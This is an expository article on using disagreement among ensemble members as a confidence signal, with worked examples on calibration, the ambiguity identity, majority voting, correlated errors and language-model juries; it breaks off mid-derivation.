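# Disagreement among ensemble members as a measure of confidence in individual decisions

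## What an ensemble is and what confidence in one decision means

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models that engineers train for the same task and combine to reach one decision. Combining models often reduces error. Engineers can also compare the models' separate outputs, which are similar on some inputs and vary widely on others. Many researchers and engineers treat the amount of variation on a given input as a sign of how much to trust the ensemble's decision on that input.

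Suppose a hospital has five image classifiers, each trained separately to detect the same disease. On Monday's scan, all five give a probability of 0.9 that the disease is present. On Tuesday's scan, they give 0.98, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.12. The averages are 0.9 and 0.6, so the combined decision is "disease" both times, but Tuesday's patient has more reason to ask for a second look. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. Five networks of the same design classified thyroid images as benign or malignant. The system sent an image to a radiologist if the five disagreed too much or if their average probability fell in a middle range, which happened for about 31% of the images.

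### The parts of an ensemble

A classifier is trained on a training set, a collection of examples with known answers, such as scans that doctors have labelled. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers step by step until the outputs fit the labels well. Given a new scan, a neural network classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. With logits of 2.2 for disease and 0 for no disease, the probability of disease is 9.03 / (9.03 + 1), or 0.90.

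Each model in an ensemble is a member. If M members give an answer the probabilities p₁ to p_M, the averaged prediction for that answer is (p₁ + … + p_M) / M. The ensemble's decision is the answer with the highest average, and that average is the mean confidence. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep ensemble as averaging in this way over neural networks trained from different random starting weights.

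Majority vote is the cruder alternative to averaging. Each member votes for the answer it gives the highest probability, and the answer with the most votes wins. The two methods can produce different decisions. If three members give disease a probability of 0.55 and two give it 0.05, the vote is three to two for disease, but averaging gives a probability of 0.35 and the decision "no disease".

Averaging also discards information about how much the members disagree. Tuesday's 0.6 came from members far apart, but five members that all gave 0.6 would have produced the same mean. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to a group of doctors who make contradictory diagnoses, and the second to a group who are each too unsure to make one. A patient might well act differently in the two cases, even though the mean confidence can be the same.

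### One decision against the average

People usually judge a classifier by running it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. If the ensemble is right on 920 scans out of 1,000, its accuracy is 92%. That figure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the system, but it is of little use to an individual patient because it is the same for every scan.

A confidence score is a number attached to one decision, and higher values are meant to indicate more trustworthy decisions. Mean confidence is one such score, and low disagreement among members can serve as another. Since a single decision is either right or wrong, nobody can check a stated 0.9 against one outcome. Checking it requires collecting every decision that received a 0.9 and counting how many were right. The choice of group matters because, as Heiss and colleagues point out, a classifier's probabilities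 can be correct on average over a whole data set while being too high for unfamiliar inputs and too low for familiar ones.

### Ranking and calibration

A good confidence score provides both error ranking and calibration. Error ranking means that wrong decisions get lower scores than right ones. Calibration means that the score equals the observed frequency of correct decisions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains that of ten predictions made with confidence 0.7, seven should be correct, and that accuracy must match confidence at every other level too.

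*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) stresses that these requirements are independent. The table gives four possible scores for the same ten decisions, eight right and two wrong.

| Score | On the eight right decisions | On the two wrong decisions | Ranks errors? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all | 0.80 on both | No | Yes |
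| B | 0.95 on all | 0.85 on both | Yes, perfectly | No |
| C | 1.00 on five, 0.60 on three | 0.60 on both | Yes, in part | Yes |
| D | 0.95 on all | 0.95 on both | No | No |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since decisions marked 0.80 are right 80% of the time, but it is useless for choosing which decisions to check. Score B separates both errors from the correct decisions, but its 0.85 is badly misleading if read as the probability that a decision is right.

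Both failures occur in practice. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examines a system in which AI agents propose candidate answers, each with a confidence. Answers with higher confidence were usually better, but the confidences overstated how often answers were correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.10 in the first difficulty tier to between 0.31 and 0.41 in tiers six to ten, while the ranking of answers by confidence worsened more gradually. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found the reverse with label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly softened targets instead of full certainty. It brought confidence into line with accuracy but made right and wrong answers harder to separate.

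Whether confidence scores must be calibrated or only rank cases correctly depends on how they are used. A hospital whose doctors have time to re-read 20% of scans needs only ranking, because it can use past cases to find the cut-off and send every scan below it for review. As Jaeger and colleagues note, that procedure doesn't require calibration. Calibration is necessary when somebody acts on the number itself. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as performing a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 0.1, and a miscalibrated probability can lead to the wrong decision.

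Poor calibration is generally easier to fix than poor ranking. If a score ranks decisions correctly by their chance of being right, some increasing function will convert it into a calibrated probability, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. But no strictly increasing function can fix a bad ranking, because it leaves the order unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one fitted constant, improves ranking only modestly. Larger gains require scores that draw on richer information, and the paper lists ensembles as one source.

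### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether a particular radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, would remain even for someone who knew the true process completely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process. For example, a classifier trained on three scans of a rare tumour may give an uncertain prediction for a fourth that an experienced specialist would recognise at once.

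Many papers apply this division directly to ensembles, treating the uncertainty in each member's prediction as aleatoric and the disagreement among members as epistemic. But the division itself is disputed, even for dice. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that a roll is predictable given enough detail about the throw, so its uncertainty is aleatoric only in a model that ignores that detail. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether houses will sell within a month from price and floor area alone. Its predictions have a lot of uncertainty that seems irreducible, but much of it can disappear once the model also receives the location.

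Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the probability of an outcome to two candidates, exactly 0 and exactly 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means how many candidates remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two popular definitions cannot both hold. One equates epistemic uncertainty with a standard measure of disagreement among candidate models, and the other with whatever uncertainty more training data would remove. The proof constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary data removes the disagreement, although one observation of a different kind does.

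Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues conclude in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss. Others, including Sale and colleagues, defend the division. As *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises their position, the terms make sense relative to a stated modelling setup, which fixes what may change. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* largely accepts this, but argues that researchers must name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty, since more data, more computation and a more flexible model each remove different uncertainties. Heiss and colleagues think the conflicts matter less in practice, because most of the formulas identify roughly the same cases as highly uncertain.

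It is safest to treat disagreement as a measurement of the ensemble's members, without assuming what caused it. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of several methods, including deep ensembles, in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that were meant to be separate had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Two estimates that rank the inputs so similarly are unlikely to be isolating different causes.

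### Measuring how good a confidence score is

Four measures recur in the research on ensembles, and the scores in the table above show how they differ.

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, averaged over the test set. A prediction of 0.9 for disease has a loss of 0.11 if the patient has the disease and 2.30 if not, and the loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty. Log loss depends on both ranking and calibration. If the ten decisions each had two possible answers, the log loss would be 0.50 for score A, 0.42 for B, 0.34 for C and 0.64 for D. Score B has a lower log loss than the perfectly calibrated score A because its good ranking outweighs its bad calibration. An improvement in log loss is therefore not enough to tell which property improved.

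Expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates calibration. The evaluator sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of decisions in it. Pavlovic works through nine predictions in five equal-width bins, three of which contain anything:

(2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.0625) + (3/9 × 0.20) = 0.104

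A perfect ECE is zero. With bins a tenth wide, scores A and C both achieve it, while B gets 0.21 and D gets 0.15. Score A is uninformative, so its perfect result illustrates a well-known weakness of ECE. ECE also depends on the bins. Cutting Pavlovic's nine predictions into ten bins instead of five raises the ECE to about 0.18, or to 0.24 if the prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of the two bins it borders. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model could score worse than a mediocre one when data were scarce. *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows that ECE can be low even when a model makes a few highly confident errors, which is a problem in medicine, where those errors do the most harm.

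Even so, large differences in ECE are meaningful. Sadib and colleagues' thyroid ensemble had an ECE of 0.014 on the collection of 5,000 images used to develop it and, without adjustment, 0.190 on 614 images from a different collection.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a confidence score ranks decisions. For error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, as A and D do. Score C gets 0.81 and score B a perfect 1. AUROC also often refers to how well a classifier separates the classes, for instance malignant from benign. Sadib and colleagues report this second kind, 0.938 on the development collection and 0.787 on the outside one, which does not measure error detection.

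Jaeger and colleagues point out that AUROC for errors does not account for how many errors the classifier makes. A method that damages the classifier can add mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises the AUROC even though the whole system has become worse.

The curve of error against the share of decisions accepted takes both into account. Researchers call it the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" is the share accepted and "risk" is the error rate among those decisions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes constructing it by keeping only the most confident fraction of predictions, deferring the rest, recording the error rate among those kept, and repeating this for every fraction up to the whole test set. With score B, the error rate stays at zero until the system has accepted 80% of decisions, then climbs to 20% when it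 accepts them all. With score A, the order is arbitrary, so the expected error is 20% at every point. A hospital can use such a curve to find the largest share of scans it can leave to the machine at an error rate it will tolerate.

A single number makes it easier to compare many methods, and Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under this curve, where lower is better. A partly overlapping team, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because each one is a large share of the accepted decisions when few have been accepted. Their alternative divides the accepted errors by all decisions, including the deferred ones, before taking the area. In their tests of 13 confidence scores, this substantially changed the ranking on five of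 six data sets.

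## Why averaging several models reduces error

The average of several estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates, because some are too high, others are too low, and their errors partly cancel. Suppose three models estimate the width of a 10-millimetre tumour as 8, 11 and 12 millimetres. The average is 10.33, which is closer than any of the three. When error is measured as squared error, the benefit of averaging can be calculated exactly and depends only on how far the models disagree.

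### The ambiguity identity

The result comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Squared error is the square of the gap between an output and the truth. Let y be the truth, fᵢ the output of member i, and f̄ the average output. A short proof by Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, splits each member's error into two parts, its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

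fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

average of (fᵢ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f̄ − y) × average of (fᵢ − f̄)

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus the ambiguity, which is the variance of the members' outputs around their average on one input. This also holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and sum to 1.

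| Output | Squared error (truth is 10) | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5.444 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.778 |
| Average of the column | 3 | 2.889 |

The ensemble error is therefore 3 − 2.889 = 0.111, which matches the square of 10.333 − 10.

Ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error never exceeds that of its average member, though it can exceed that of its best member. If the tumour were 11 millimetres wide, the second model would be exactly right and the ensemble would have an error of 0.444. But as Brown and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input. Picking a member at random would give the average member error in expectation, and the ensemble improves on that.

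Ambiguity doesn't depend on the true value y, so an engineer can compute it on unlabelled inputs. This makes it attractive as a warning sign, but it guarantees little. If the tumour were 20 millimetres wide, the outputs 8, 11 and 12 would still have an ambiguity of 2.889, but the ensemble error would be 93.4. Since ensemble error can't be negative, ambiguity is a lower bound on average member error. High ambiguity therefore means that average member error is high, though the members' average may still be nearly right, as it was when the true width was 10. Low ambiguity proves nothing about error, as Krogh and Vedelsby noted.

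The identity also applies to probabilities, with the truth coded as 1 or 0. Tuesday's scan, with outputs of 0.98, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.12, has an ambiguity of 0.106. If the patient has the disease, the average member's squared error is 0.266 and the ensemble's is 0.160. If not, the errors are 0.466 and 0.360. In both cases, averaging reduces the error by 0.106, which is the ambiguity. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses this form of the identity for ensembles of AI forecasters that answer yes-or-no questions.

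### Buying disagreement with accuracy

The identity suggests that making an ensemble's members disagree more, without making them individually worse, would improve the ensemble. Krogh and Vedelsby tested one way to do this on a square wave, a function that jumps back and forth between two values. They trained five networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, on 200 random examples. They held out K examples from each network's training, with as little overlap as possible between the five held-out sets. At K = 40, the sets didn't overlap, and each network trained on the remaining 160 examples. They expected the members' errors to rise with less data, but hoped that ambiguity would rise by more.

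Averaged over 12 runs, the ensemble's error was the same at K = 40 as at K = 0. By the identity, the members' average error must have risen by as much as the ambiguity did. Krogh and Vedelsby took this as support for a weaker form of their conjecture, but added that in other set-ups the curve of error against K could take "almost any form".

The selection of runs also complicates the comparison, which included only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks converged, meaning that training settled on a solution. With nothing held out (K = 0), no network converged in about half of the runs, which seldom happened when examples were held out. Counting every run would have made K = 0 look significantly worse because of these training failures, not because the members agreed too much.

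Krogh and Vedelsby estimated each member's error on its held-out examples and subtracted the ambiguity. The result agreed well with the ensemble's error on 1,000 random inputs.

Later work confirms that more disagreement does not always reduce an ensemble's error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of small networks with 20 hidden units and ensembles of larger networks with 100, on images of handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because each was much better on its own. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), notes that attempts to raise disagreement usually also change the members' own errors, so the ensemble's error may rise or fall. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) cites earlier findings that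 deliberately maximising disagreement can increase error.

### Why correlation sets a floor

The identity describes members that already exist. Predicting what more members would add requires treating each output as random, since another training run, with different starting weights or different data, would have produced a different number. Suppose each of M outputs has the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum has M terms of σ² and M(M − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

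variance of the average = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/M]

*AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, (σ²/M) × [1 + (M − 1)r]. The table shows the share of one model's variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation r | 1 member | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.90 |

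Adding members shrinks only the term (1 − r)/M. The other term, r, comes from errors that members make in the same direction, which averaging cannot cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, five members remove 40% of the variance, and adding more can never raise that above 50%.

By the same algebra, ambiguity equals, on average, the variance that averaging removes, which is σ² × (1 − r) × (1 − 1/M). At r = 0.5 and M = 5, that is 0.4σ², and the 0.6σ² left in the ensemble's output does not appear as disagreement. As r approaches 1, the members' outputs converge on every input and the ambiguity falls to zero, even though the error remains.

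Averaging also does not reduce bias that all members share. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average output of models from many runs of the training procedure. Brown and colleagues give the example of networks that estimate the sine of 2, which is about 0.909. If the training procedure tends to produce estimates that are too high, averaging more networks makes the result converge on a value that is too high. Wood and colleagues prove that an ensemble of models from one family has the same bias as its members, whereas mixing sufficiently different families reduces it. Their result holds for squared error and several other losses, each with its own rule for combining outputs.

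A similar formula applies to averaging classifiers' probability estimates. Brown and colleagues describe Tumer and Ghosh's analysis of the avoidable errors a classifier makes when it puts the boundary between two classes in slightly the wrong place. Averaging M classifiers multiplies these errors by the same factor as before, (1 + δ(M − 1))/M, where δ is the correlation between the classifiers' errors in estimating the probabilities. The formula depends on assumptions that real classifiers meet only roughly, including that all members' errors have equal variance.

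### Majority votes

Some classifiers output only an answer, which leaves nothing to average. The classic argument for letting them vote appears in Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of M members errs with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of members, the majority is wrong when more than half of them err:

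P(majority wrong) = sum over all k > M/2 of C(M, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members err. If five members each have a 20% error rate, the chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.0512. Four errors add 0.0064 and five add 0.0003, so the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. With 21 such members, it is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

Majority voting increases error if members err more than half the time. Five independent members with error rates of 60% produce a wrong majority 68% of the time, and 21 of them do so 83% of the time. At exactly 50%, voting leaves the error rate unchanged. With more than two possible answers, voting can still help when members err more than half the time, because wrong votes may split. The right answer can win with two votes out of five if the other three go to three different answers.

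The reduction in error depends mostly on members erring independently, which trained models rarely do. Suppose that all five members give the same answer on a randomly chosen half of inputs and err independently on the rest. Each still has an error rate of 20%, and the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.5. The majority is then wrong 12.9% of the time instead of 5.8%, and would be wrong 10% of the time even with unlimited members. An average error rate also conceals inputs that are hard for every member, where extra votes make a wrong majority more likely.

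*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives an upper limit on the majority's error that depends on the correlation. For five members with error rates of 20%, the limit is 26% at zero correlation and 52% at a correlation of 0.5. Both limits are far above the 5.8% and 12.9% in the examples, so the limit shows the direction of the effect but is too loose to predict its size.

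### What carries over to log loss

Wood and colleagues write that the ambiguity identity is "often erroneously cited as the reason why all ensembles work". The identity holds for squared error when the ensemble averages its members' outputs, but most classifiers are trained on log loss. Log loss has an exact counterpart only if the ensemble averages its members' logits and then applies softmax, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

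Deep ensembles usually average their members' probabilities rather than their logits. Wood and colleagues prove that the ensemble's log loss is still never worse than the average member's, but the size of the gain then depends on the true answer. If one member gives disease a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, averaging their probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging their logits gives 0.75.

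| True answer | Average member loss | Loss after averaging probabilities | Loss after averaging logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.399 | 0.357 (gain 0.043) | 0.288 (gain 0.112) |
| No disease | 1.498 | 1.204 (gain 0.294) | 1.386 (gain 0.112) |

Averaging logits gains 0.112 whether or not the patient has the disease, so an engineer can calculate the gain before knowing the diagnosis. Averaging probabilities gains less than that if the patient has the disease and more if not. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* overlooks this difference. It states that an ensemble's gain in log score exactly equals the disagreement among its members, but the ensemble in its derivation averages probabilities.

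Squared error and log loss are both convex, so the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the members' separate losses. Mattei and Garreau (2023) show in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that, with a convex loss, adding members never raises the expected loss of the average if all members are interchangeable, meaning that there is no reason to expect one to do better than another.

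### Why accuracy is different

Accuracy, which counts each decision as right or wrong, is not convex. A tiny change in the average, from 0.51 to 0.49, can turn a right decision into a wrong one. Mattei and Garreau built an ensemble from a single network that distinguished melanomas from benign growths in skin images, switching off different random units to create each member. As they added members, log loss fell steadily, but accuracy had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images where a very large ensemble would be right and fell on those where it would be wrong, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Their theorems predict this pattern for independent members, under some technical conditions.

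Accuracy has no equivalent of the ambiguity identity either. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any rule of combining members, the difference between the average member's error rate and the ensemble's depends on the true labels, so whether combining helped can't be determined from the members' outputs alone. They derive such identities for losses that split neatly into bias and variance, but left open exactly which losses do. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considered continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the truth. Of these, only Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error and a form of log loss, and losses that become Bregman divergences after a change of variables split this way.

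Heskes's result rules out even absolute error, the distance from the truth. Take the tumour estimates of 8, 11 and 12. If the truth is 10, the members are off by 1.67 on average and the ensemble by 0.33. If the truth is 20, both figures are 9.67, so averaging gains nothing even though the members disagree just as much.

With majority voting, an ensemble can be less accurate than its average member. Suppose two of five members are always right, and the other three all err on the same 20% of inputs. The average error rate is 12%, but on those inputs the three outvote the two, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim et al., 2023) shows that in the worst case the majority's error rate approaches twice the average.

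They also give a condition, "competence", that excludes such cases. Loosely, the majority must be right in close votes at least as often as it is wrong. Formally, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of members that are wrong on an input must be at least t but below 1/2 at least as often as it is between 1/2 and 1 − t. Under this condition, the majority vote is never less accurate than the average member. The condition held in nearly all of their tests on real data, with slight violations on two of seven language tasks.

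How much voting helps depends on the disagreement rate divided by the average error rate. The disagreement rate is the chance that two members, drawn at random with repeats allowed, give different answers. For competent ensembles choosing between two answers, voting cuts the error rate by a fraction between this ratio minus 1 and the ratio itself. For the five independent members with 20% error rates, the disagreement rate is 25.6% and the ratio is 1.28. By the theorem, the cut must be at least 28%, and the actual cut, from 20% to 5.8%, is 71%.

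In experiments, the ratio's correlation with the benefit was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Theisen and colleagues found that voting helped much less when the members were networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. The ratio was below 1 on all seven language tasks for an ensemble of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from a different starting point. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, kept the benefit of voting. A tree stops growing once it fits its training data perfectly, so it can't grow further into the range where the benefit shrinks.

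Some of the same researchers later tried to predict the majority's error rate more precisely. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, introduce "polarization", which is the share of inputs on which most members are wrong, divided by the average squared share of wrong members. If members that err on the same input mostly choose the same wrong answer, the majority's error rate is at most about

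polarization × (average error rate − half the disagreement rate)

Computing polarization directly requires knowing how often most members are wrong, which is almost the quantity the formula should predict. The formula is therefore useful only if polarization is predictable, and Kim and colleagues found that it was nearly constant for a given data set. They conjecture that it stays below 4/3 for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly, and it did for all but one of the networks they tested. If the average error rate is 10%, the disagreement rate is 8% and polarization is 4/3, the majority's error rate is at most about 8%. Kim and colleagues also worked out how disagreement changes as an ensemble grows, which let them use just three trained classifiers to predict the error rates of larger ensembles with considerable accuracy on several image data sets.

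## Why agreement is evidence that a decision is right

If members erred independently, a unanimous vote would almost always be right. If five independent members choose between two answers and each has an error rate of 20%, all five are right on 33% of inputs and all five are wrong on 0.03%, so about one unanimous decision in 1,000 is wrong. Trained models do not err independently, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Hansen and Salamon allowed for this with a model of input difficulty taken from research on software reliability.

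### Inputs that are hard for every member

That research concerned redundant software, in which several teams separately write programs for the same task and the computer acts on the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how often the majority would be wrong. They considered all the programs that programmers might have written for the task and defined θ(x) as the share that would fail on input x. For an ensemble, the possible members are all the models that the training procedure could produce, and θ(x) is the share of them that get x wrong.

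If the members are drawn at random from the possible ones, each errs on a fixed input with probability θ, independently of the others. The earlier formula for majority votes therefore applies to each input separately, with θ in place of the average error rate. Averaging over the inputs gives the results for a whole test set.

Across different inputs, the errors are no longer independent. The chance that two members both err on a random input is the average of θ², which can be split into two parts:

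average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two members' errors were independent, the probability that both are wrong would be the square of the average error probability. Eckhardt and Lee prove that errors are independent only if the error probability has zero variance across inputs, meaning that all inputs are equally hard, and they consider this unlikely in most applications. They compare the errors to tosses of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 in one set of conditions and 0.6 in another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

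The difference can be much larger. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of possible programs to fail. A vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, but the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

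### Unanimous and split votes

Suppose five members choose between two answers. On 90% of inputs each member errs 5% of the time, and on the other 10% each errs 60% of the time. The average error rate is 10.5%. When one member errs, a second also errs 36% of the time, because the first error makes it likely that the input is hard.

All five members are right on 77.4% of the easy inputs and 1.0% of the hard ones. They are all wrong on 7.8% of the hard inputs and almost never on the easy ones. Weighting by 0.9 and 0.1 gives

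all right: 0.9 × 0.774 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.697
all wrong: 0.9 × 0.0000003 + 0.1 × 0.078 = 0.008

So a unanimous decision is wrong about 1.1% of the time. The same calculation for split votes gives the third column of the table. The second column shows the results if errors are independent at the same average rate of 10.5%, and the last column shows the results if the error rate on hard inputs is 98% instead of 60%.

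| Vote | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong if hard inputs have 60% error | Wrong if hard inputs have 98% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.002% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| 4–1 | 0.16% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| 3–2 | 10.5% | 45.7% | 6.7% |

When each member is wrong on 60% of hard inputs, agreement is good evidence that a decision is right. A 3–2 decision is about 40 times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one. Most of this difference arises because the vote is evidence of whether the input is easy or hard. Easy inputs account for 99% of unanimous votes, while hard inputs account for 74% of 3–2 votes. But assuming that members err independently would underestimate the error rate of unanimous decisions by a factor of about 500.

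At 98%, unanimous decisions are instead wrong more often than split ones. Nearly all members make the same mistake on hard inputs, and about nine in ten of the ensemble's errors are unanimous. Two random members disagree on an input with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is the same for θ = 0.02 and θ = 0.98. Disagreement therefore indicates how close θ is to one half, but not whether almost every member is right or almost every member is wrong. Agreement is evidence that a decision is right only to the extent that inputs almost every member gets wrong are rare.

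Adding members does not remove this problem. With unlimited members, the split on each input would match θ exactly. If 60% of members erred on each hard input, the majority would be wrong on all of them, raising the ensemble's error rate from 6.9% to 10%, but the 60–40 split would identify each wrong decision. If 98% erred, wrong decisions would have a 98–2 split and so appear more certain than right ones, which would have a 95–5 split.

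When there are more than two answers, members can err without agreeing, since their wrong answers may differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, extends the difficulty model to this case and tests it on language models. In its simplest form, the extension adds a number s, the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. All M models then agree on a wrong answer with probability

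sᴹ × average of θᴹ

Liu measured the models' accuracy, the correlation of their errors and the pattern of their wrong answers on seven test sets, then used these measurements in the statistical model to predict how often the panel's most common answer would be right. The predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, but by almost 10 on one set of contest mathematics problems.

When four language models from different developers agreed unanimously, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics set MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on the general-knowledge set MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, they were unanimous on only about 13% of questions and unanimously wrong on 3%, so nearly a quarter of their unanimous answers were wrong. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was 37%, which is low for such models and may partly reflect the test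 set-up. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that almost every pair of models it compared gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

### What disagreement guarantees

The ambiguity identity implies, without any assumptions about difficulty, that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Low ambiguity does not guarantee low error, however. For the tumour estimates of 8, 11 and 12 millimetres, the members' root-mean-square error must be at least √2.889, or about 1.7 millimetres, whatever the true width.

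A similar rule applies to votes between two answers. In a 3–2 vote, either two or three members are wrong, so their error rate is at least 40%. In a unanimous vote, either none or all are wrong. If two classifiers disagree on 12% of the scans in a test set, exactly one is wrong on each of those scans, so their average error rate is at least 6%. These minimums apply to the members, and the combined decision may still be right, as it is when the three in the majority are right.

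*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses the identity in the other direction, to show when models must agree. For two models it becomes

average of (f₁ − f₂)² = 4 × (average member error − error of their average)

Suppose the average of the two models belongs to the same family as they do. Its error is then no lower than that of the best model in the family. If the error of each of the two models is within ε of that minimum, their average squared difference is at most 4ε. Well-trained models from one family therefore have to agree, even if the best model in the family is poor. For example, if scans were too blurred to show a tumour's width, every well-trained model would predict roughly the average width of all tumours, and the models would agree closely while making large errors.

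Low disagreement between two models can limit their error only if one of them is known on other grounds to be accurate. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a second model, called a surrogate, whose error rate has a tight theoretical limit. It then limits the main model's error rate by adding the surrogate's limit to the rate at which the two models disagree. For example, if the surrogate errs on at most 4% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the main model errs on at most 7%.

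### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Two classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs could disagree on between 0% and 20% of them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate sets of examples and found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. They found this in image networks and in decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. An engineer could therefore estimate a classifier's error rate by measuring how often two such classifiers disagree on unlabelled data.

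*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the match roughly holds even when both networks learn from the same examples. The table gives the paper's averages over 100 networks for each arrangement, trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
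|---|---|---|
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Deep ensembles use the arrangement in the second row, where disagreement underestimates the error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was wider, with 68.1% error and 59.5% disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match through calibration, and the argument is short when there are two answers. Let q be the share of possible members that answer "disease" on a scan. Two random members disagree if the first answers "disease" and the second does not, or the reverse:

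disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now assume that these shares are calibrated, so that of all scans with a given q, a fraction q really show the disease. On those scans, a random member errs with probability 1 − q. On the remaining fraction, 1 − q, it errs with probability q:

error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

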